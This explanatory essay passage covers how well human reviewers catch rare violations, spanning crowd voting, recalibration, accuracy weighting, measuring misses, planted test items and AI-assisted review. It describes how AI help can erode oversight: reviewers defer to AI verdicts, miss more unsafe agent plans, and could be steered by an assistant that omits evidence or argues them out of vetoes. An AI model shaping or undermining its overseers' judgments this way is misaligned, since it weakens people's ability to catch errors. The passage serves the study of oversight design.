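*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), by Epping, Caplin and colleagues, tests how crowds perform when targets are rare. People judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed a "blast", a cancerous cell. The researchers began with data from earlier experiments on 96 students, who knew how common blasts would be in each block of pictures. For each picture, the researchers drew seven students' answers at random and took the majority.

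When blasts made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the pictures, the majority made fewer errors of both kinds than the average student. When blasts made up only 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of them and the majority missed even more, as Condorcet's condition predicts when voters are wrong more than half the time. The increase was probably small, since seven independent voters with that miss rate would together miss about 52%. When blasts made up 90% of the pictures, the same thing happened with false alarms.

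The field experiment took place on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants received no feedback on two thirds of the pictures, and 20% of those showed blasts. The remaining third, mixed in with these, were test pictures with known answers. Participants received feedback on the test pictures, and their answers to them determined the prizes. Epping and colleagues varied the share of blasts among the test pictures (20% or 50%) and the form of the answer (yes or no, or a probability). They then combined nine people's answers for each picture.

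When 20% of the test pictures showed blasts, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of other cells. A majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers still missed 28% of blasts. Voting helped, but slightly less than it would have if people's errors had been independent, in which case the majority would have missed 17% to 27%.

Epping and colleagues tested three remedies:

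- Raising the share of blasts among the test pictures to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms, for individuals and crowds alike.
- Asking for probabilities made individuals no more accurate, but the average of nine probabilities missed far fewer blasts than the majority of nine yes-or-no answers. A vote treats "45% likely" and "2% likely" as the same "no", while an average keeps the difference.
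- Recalibration used the test pictures to correct the probabilities. Correcting each person's answers separately backfired when only 20% of test pictures showed blasts, and individual misses rose to almost 60%. Correcting the crowd's averages as well brought its misses down to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

The recalibration formula stretches and shifts a probability p on the log-odds scale:

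ln(new odds) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The researchers chose α and β to fit the known answers. Before they corrected the averages, about 75% of the pictures that the crowd gave a probability between 2/7 and 3/7 of being blasts were in fact blasts. A 50% cut-off classed all of these pictures as non-blasts, even though the crowd had noticed signs of blasts in them. Lowering the number of flags needed for a veto makes roughly the same correction, but more crudely.

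This is the best evidence that combining reviewers can overcome the low-prevalence effect, but it comes from one visual task with a base rate of 20%, which is much higher than the rate of dangerous commands. Recalibration is also fitted only to the test items. It cannot help with a kind of violation that nobody planted, or with one that doesn't make reviewers even slightly suspicious.

### Weighting reviewers by their accuracy

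The rules so far give everyone an equal vote, although some reviewers are better than others. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers, in a paper on patient records called *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label video clips for signs of boredom and confusion, sets out the procedure:

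1. Estimate the right answer for each item from everyone's labels.
2. Treat these answers as correct and work out each reviewer's error rates.
3. Estimate the answers again, taking these error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough, or for a fixed number of rounds.

For vetoes, step 3 starts with the base-rate odds that an output is a violation. It multiplies them by (1 − m)/f for each reviewer who flagged the output and by m/(1 − f) for each reviewer who passed it, using that reviewer's own m and f.

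Suppose one output in 20 is a violation. One reviewer misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs. Two others each miss 60% of violations and wrongly flag 10% of acceptable outputs. If only the good reviewer flags an output, there is about a 68% chance that it is a violation, but a majority vote would pass it. If only the two poor reviewers flag it, the chance is about 8%, but a majority vote would veto it.

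Companies have used this kind of weighting at scale. According to *QUEST* (2021), Facebook built a system called CLARA that combines several moderators' decisions by estimating their error patterns and how common violations are. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) says that the Dawid–Skene method beats majority voting when reviewers have different error patterns. Weighting makes little difference if all reviewers err in the same way.

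The method also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given the right answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplified version of reality that has nevertheless proved very useful. But the assumption fails when reviewers share blind spots. If each reviewer passes 30 of 100 violations, including 10 that everyone passes, the labels contain no evidence that those 10 are violations. Even if the method identified the other 90 perfectly, it would count 20 misses in 90 for each reviewer and estimate a miss rate of 22% instead of 30%. An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is, but it uses the same labels, so a violation that everyone passes looks like an easy, harmless item.

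A reviewer who knows more than the others can lose influence. Suppose one of five moderators recognises a coded insult and flags 20 posts that contain it, while the other four pass them all. Step 1 will probably label the posts harmless, and step 2 will then count the 20 flags as false alarms. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) similarly warns that weighting annotators to better predict the majority's label could exclude minority perspectives even more than an ordinary vote does.

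*JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels by people and AI models, tries to avoid this by allowing that judges may agree either because the label is right or because they share a bias. It updates the probability of each explanation as new judgments arrive. This better reflects the uncertainty of a unanimous pass, but telling the two explanations apart still requires evidence from a judge who is unlikely to share the bias.

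### When a lone flag is noise and when it is the signal

If one reviewer flags an output and all the others pass it, a majority rule discards the flag and an any-one rule obeys it. How much the flag is worth depends on how much the others' passes are worth. With equally good, independent reviewers, a lone flag multiplies the odds of a violation by:

(1 − m)/f × (m/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻¹

If one of three reviewers flags an action and the other two pass it, and each reviewer misses 30% of violations and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, their verdicts together multiply the odds of a violation by 1.4. At a base rate of 0.5%, the chance of a violation rises only to 0.7%, so the flag is very likely a false alarm. For three people like the Claude Code testers, the odds are multiplied by 3.6 and the chance rises to about 1.8%, because passes from inattentive people are weak evidence against a flag.

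The formula is misleading when the person who raised the flag has seen or understood something the others haven't. Only one of the 33 code reviewers who had no special instructions noticed that the program was logging passwords, and a vote among them would have approved the code. The people best placed to judge whether a statement is hate speech may be members of the group it targets. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) point out in *When the Majority is Wrong* that this group can be a small fraction of the reviewers. Their model predicts how members of the targeted group would rate a text, instead of taking the majority's label as the truth.

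When only one reviewer flags a violation, the flag is more likely to be a mistake if the others know the subject equally well and read the same material with equal care. It is more likely to be correct if that reviewer has relevant expertise, read the full log while the others read a summary, or can point to a specific line that breaks the rule. Sometimes the reviewers agree on the facts but differ in their values, and then no way of weighting their verdicts can settle who is right.

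A majority label erases differences between reviewers. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained a model on majority labels from HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled for hate speech. The model was right about 80% of the time on posts where the annotators had agreed and 58% where they hadn't. It was also more confident in its errors on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts than a model that learned each annotator's labels separately. However, the second model's accuracy dropped even further on disputed posts.

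When only one reviewer raises a flag, it is often better to send it, with the reason for it, to someone who can check. The check may take far less effort than the original review, because the checker knows where to look. In the Dutch screening programme, 612 women were recalled only because of the second reader, and 82 of them (13%) had cancer, compared with 21% of the women recalled by the first reader and less than 1% of all the women screened.

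The number of checks can still be large. With three reviewers at the 30% and 5% error rates, 10,000 outputs would produce about 1,350 lone flags on harmless outputs and nine on violations. Reviewers can also overturn a correct flag when they discuss it. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* examined pairs of radiologists who settled their disagreements by consensus. Consensus raised the share of cancers they detected from 63.9% to 68.6%, but in one case the pair dismissed a cancer that the first reader had flagged.

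## Choosing, testing and assisting reviewers

A panel vote cannot catch a violation that every member would let through. Developers can also look for better reviewers, measure how much their reviewers miss, or have an AI system help them. Some companies let an AI system do the reviewing itself.

### Selecting reviewers who agree with the developers

Ouyang and colleagues describe the four-part test OpenAI used to screen the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked replies by quality. The researchers checked how often each candidate's answers on these two tasks matched their own. They also scored candidates' own replies to delicate requests out of 7, and asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers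 looked for at least 75% agreement on flags and on rankings and a writing score of 6, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgment.

For flags, 75% agreement can be easy to reach. If a quarter of the test items were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would score 75%. A screening test should therefore count misses and false alarms separately.

A bigger risk is that developers hire people who share their blind spots. Suppose developers test candidates on 100 texts, 20 of which break the rule. The developers recognise only 14 of the violations because the other six use coded insults they don't know. A candidate with the same gap agrees with them on all 100 texts, while a candidate who recognises every violation agrees on only 94. Both pass a 75% cutoff, but developers who hire the top scorers will choose the candidate who misses the insults.

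OpenAI's researchers wanted a team that could collectively recognise sensitive speech in many areas. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates to assess their own knowledge of different topics and cultural groups. This was a partial safeguard, because people may not realise which coded terms they don't know.

OpenAI's screening doesn't seem to have distorted rankings much. Contractors who had not taken the test preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened contractors did. But InstructGPT was much better at following instructions, so it was easy for both groups to prefer it, and their agreement doesn't show that they would flag the same violations.

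Jury learning, a method Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the choice of reviewers explicit. A model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a text. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, and the system predicts its verdict. For instance, half the jurors might belong to the group that a type of abuse usually targets. The developer can also see which verdicts would change if the jury had different members.

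This is useful when reviewers disagree about values, for example over whether a slur quoted for teaching is acceptable, because the developer has to state whose view will count. Someone must still justify the choice of jury, and the system can only imitate the kinds of people who labelled its training data. If none of them would have recognised a flaw in an engineering design, no choice of jury will reveal it.

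### Expertise, practice and a talent for rare targets

Whether experts make better reviewers than crowd workers depends on why a violation is hard to judge. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed more than three times the share of silent defects that beginners did. Technical knowledge matters less when people understand a chatbot's reply equally well but disagree about whether it is acceptable. Experts may agree more in these cases because they have learned the same conventions, but those conventions could still be wrong.

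Crowd workers can also improve with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, when the same pool had more experience. Taking a majority vote in the first round raised accuracy only to 80.6%. Practice probably explains much of the improvement, though weaker workers may also have dropped out.

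Some people are much better than others at finding rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an experiment in which eight of 40 people found every rare target and three found none. In the paper's own experiment, 141 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. They found 58% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did.

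How well students found common targets was the best predictor of how well they found rare ones, and by itself accounted for about 45% of the variation between students. Adding tests of visual memory, vigilance and attention, and a measure of introversion, raised this to about 52%. Students who did well with common targets also raised fewer false alarms with rare ones, so they were better at telling targets from other shapes, not just more willing to report them. They also searched longer before concluding there was no target.

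These results suggest that developers could screen reviewers with a short test full of violations, rather than the thousands of items a test would need if violations were realistically rare. But the students did almost the same task in both conditions, and a target in one picture out of ten is still common compared with violations in approval prompts. Also, someone who is good at finding letters may know nothing about coded insults or password security.

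Screening works only where a company chooses its reviewers. It cannot choose the users who answer a coding agent's approval prompts.

### Why misses are hard to count

Developers need to know how many violations their reviewers miss. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show that accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of decisions that are correct, can be misleading. They tested a filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords on 1.7 million comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter was right about nearly 95% of the comments, when removing nothing would have been right about 94.1%, and it found only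 33% of the toxic ones.

Wei and colleagues propose that platforms instead report two figures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of removed items that really were violations. Recall is the share of all violations that the platform removed, or 100% minus the miss rate. Precision is easy to estimate by checking a sample of the removed items. Recall is harder, because reviewers have to search for violations among the items the system passed, where they are usually very rare.

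If a share p of the passed items are violations, the number of random items that people must label to estimate p to within a fraction r of its true value, with 95% confidence, is about:

n = (1.96 / r)² × (1 − p) / p

| Share of passed items that are violations | Labels needed to estimate it to within 20% |
|---|---|
| 5.9% | 1,532 |
| 1% | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 |

A better moderation system takes more labelling to measure, because fewer violations get through. Wei and colleagues reduce the labelling by using a classifier to score how likely each passed item is to be a violation, then grouping the items by score. People label more items from the groups where the answer is most uncertain, and the researchers weight the results by the size of each group. A poor classifier makes this less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still supply the labels. For the keyword filter,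 the method saved up to half of the labelling.

Wei and colleagues also applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit communities. Moderators and automated tools had removed at most 9.9% of the attacks in a politics community and at most 83.6% in a legal advice community. The true figures are probably lower, because the researchers lacked a complete record of removed comments and counted every removal as a personal attack.

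Counting user reports is not a good substitute. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. These estimates correlate only weakly with the number of user reports that Pinterest confirms, partly because people seldom report content they were looking for.

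Pinterest samples popular and risky-looking content more heavily, corrects for this afterwards, and has an AI model label the sample. Experts write or review the model's instructions and check its labels against items they have labelled themselves. Dobi and colleagues say that this takes about a fifteenth of the time of human review, costs less than a tenth as much, and produces comparable decisions.

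Mistakes by whoever checks the sample can distort the result, and when violations are rare, false alarms distort it most. If the true share of violations is θ, and the checker catches a share r of them and wrongly flags a share f of harmless items, the measured share is:

measured share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Suppose 0.1% of items are violations, and the checker catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. The measured share is about 0.19%, almost twice the true figure, and more than half of the apparent violations are false alarms. If the company knows r and f, it can recover the true share:

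θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

But it usually estimates r and f from items experts have labelled. If the experts never recognise a kind of violation, the correction cannot recover it. Human auditors are also subject to the low-prevalence effect, and violations are even rarer among passed items than in the original queue.

### What planted test items can establish

Planted test items avoid most of this searching, because the person who plants a violation already knows it is one. Suppose reviewers catch all 300 planted violations. If their true miss rate for such items were 1%, and misses were independent, the probability of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A perfect result therefore supports a miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, a perfect result on n items supports a miss rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level.

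This applies only to the kinds of violation that someone planted, and the evidence is weaker for each kind separately. If the 300 items include 30 from each of ten kinds, catching all of them is evidence only that the miss rate for any one kind is below about 10%.

An audit of randomly chosen passes can reveal kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant, but it measures the share of violations missed much less precisely than planted violations do. If auditors find no violations in 3,000 passes, then probably fewer than about 0.1% of all passes are violations. But if violations make up only 0.5% of the original queue, reviewers could still be missing almost a fifth of them.

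| Perfect result | Miss rate it supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 300 planted violations of one kind | Below about 1% for that kind |
| Reviewers catch 30 planted violations of each of ten kinds | Below about 10% for each kind |
| Auditors find no violations in 3,000 random passes (base rate 0.5%) | Below about 20% for all violations the auditors can recognise |

Planting violations can also distort the test, because people notice more violations when violations are common. If 300 planted items made up a tenth of the queue, the test would need only 3,000 items, but the measured miss rate would be lower than the rate in ordinary work. Keeping planted items to 0.5% of the queue would mean spreading the 300 over 60,000 items, which would take someone who reviews 500 a day 120 working days. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted items if they all come from the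 same source.

The test needs harmless items too, because a reviewer who vetoes everything would catch every planted violation.

Checking whether reviewers agree with their own earlier answers is a poor alternative. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such checks for people who compare chatbot replies, because preferences often have no correct answer to test against. In the paper's model, careless annotators choose at random, so they often contradict their earlier choices. But a careless person at an approval prompt is more likely to approve everything, and would pass a consistency check perfectly.

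### Help that improves detection

AI assistants can help reviewers find mistakes they would otherwise miss, but a reviewer with an assistant doesn't always do better than the assistant alone. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code written by AI. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

The study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind did find a way to use human verdicts to improve on an AI's accuracy. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations and judged each sentence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, well above the accuracy of the workers' majority verdicts. But on the 280 sentences where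 its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested which information from the fact-checker helped workers with these difficult sentences. Showing only search results and selected quotations worked best. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, workers' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy didn't fall (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Also showing the verdict and reasoning raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong.

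With help from the quotations, people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy. This may overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff for how well it worked on the same sentences, and some workers in the assisted round had practised in earlier ones. Once workers became more skilled, quotations no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate overall.

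Quotations probably help because the worker still has to decide whether they support the sentence. An assistant for vetoes could similarly show the reviewer which file a command deletes or which words might be a coded insult, without recommending a decision. Someone must also check that the assistant selects evidence fairly, since it could leave out a fact the reviewer needs.

### Help that people merely follow

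When a reviewer knows less than the assistant, accepting the assistant's verdict can be sensible. But the reviewer then provides no separate check, because the veto is in effect the assistant's decision.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. For each question, they gave their own estimate, saw GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

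Participants were right 74% of the time without the research questions and 73% with them. They would have done as well by accepting every answer. Research also increased their confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as evidence that it was right. The research questions were often poor. Experts thought only 39% of the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers would help a non-expert reach the truth.

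Failing to find objections is weak evidence that none exist if the person would probably have missed them, just as a pass means little if the reviewer was inattentive. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so the results are less informative about experts or easier questions.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found large benefits from an unreliable assistant. On the exam questions, participants exchanged more messages with the assistant when they ended up with a wrong answer (5.6 on average) than when they ended up with a right one (4.5). Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the assistant's, which would improve their scores even if they could not spot its mistakes. But the pattern could also arise because difficult questions led to both longer conversations and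 more errors. It did not appear in the experiment's other task, which asked about long stories.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of independence across eight sets of tasks, including spotting deception and judging whether an agent's plan was safe. They collected answers from 416 people and took the most common answer among three people for each item. Without help, these groups were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so people had considerable room to correct the AI.

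People corrected it less often when they had help. One method showed them three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons for each. Another had Gemini divide the task into smaller questions and fill in the answers it was confident about.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong (three possible answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong (smaller questions) | 36.2% | 21.8% |
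| Unsafe plans that people missed (three possible answers) | 10.3% | 18.8% |
| Unsafe plans that people missed (smaller questions) | 10.3% | 15.1% |

People became more accurate where the AI was right and less accurate where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. They also recognised more of the safe plans but missed more of the unsafe ones, as would happen if they had raised their threshold for calling a plan unsafe. The researchers did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect, and they chose tasks on which AI models often fail. Following the advice of a more reliable assistant would do less harm.

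Overall accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 70% of violations. When shown an assistant's verdict, the reviewer catches 95% of the violations the assistant flags but only 40% of those it doesn't. The table compares this arrangement with one where the reviewer and the assistant judge separately and either can veto, assuming their errors are independent.

| | Assistant flags 80% of violations | Assistant flags 30% of violations |
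|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 70% caught | 70% caught |
| Reviewer sees the assistant's verdict | 84% caught | 57% caught |
| Separate verdicts, either can veto | 94% caught | 79% caught |

If the assistant flags 80% of familiar violations, a test on those violations would show that it helps the reviewer. But if it flags only 30% of a new kind of violation, the reviewer would do better without it. When the reviewer and the assistant give separate verdicts, they catch more violations in both cases but also raise more false alarms.

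Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for a judgment before showing them the AI's advice. An experiment by Recchia and colleagues suggests that this isn't enough, since participants gave an estimate first and still came to trust wrong answers. A developer could let a reviewer's initial veto stand unless someone else overturns it. The AI could then add vetoes of its own but could not talk the reviewer out of one.

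### Replacing human reviewers

If reviewers mostly follow the AI, a company may question whether it needs to pay them. Meta said in November 2026 that its AI moderation made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Employees have described errors on nuanced posts and on posts in languages other than English.

Meta's percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If human reviewers catch 40 of 50 violations, finding 10% more means catching 44, and the miss rate falls from 20% to 12%. If they catch only 20, finding 10% more means catching 22, and the miss rate falls only from 60% to 56%. A 13% fall in mistakes could also come almost entirely from fewer false alarms, because harmless posts greatly outnumber violations.

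Meta's figures and the employees' accounts can both be true. Suppose 90% of human reviewers' mistakes are on English posts and 10% are on posts in other languages. If AI makes 25% fewer mistakes in English and 95% more in other languages, total mistakes fall by 13%, but moderation gets much worse for speakers of the other languages.

The employees' accounts show where the AI may fail but not how often, and people tend to remember striking errors. Meta has a commercial interest in showing that cheaper moderation is also better. Meta could settle the question by having people and AI judge the same posts, then publishing the miss and false-alarm rates of both for each language and rule. Fluent speakers who know the local slang would need to supply the correct answers.

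Replacing human reviewers with AI is easiest to justify for violations that are visible and common enough to test. Anthropic's classifier, for example, was a far better safeguard against clearly dangerous commands than its paid testers were. The case is weaker when a decision depends on irony, local politics or a reclaimed slur, because a company needs competent human judgments to check whether the AI is right. If it dismisses the people who can make those judgments, it may also be unable to tell when the AI gets worse.
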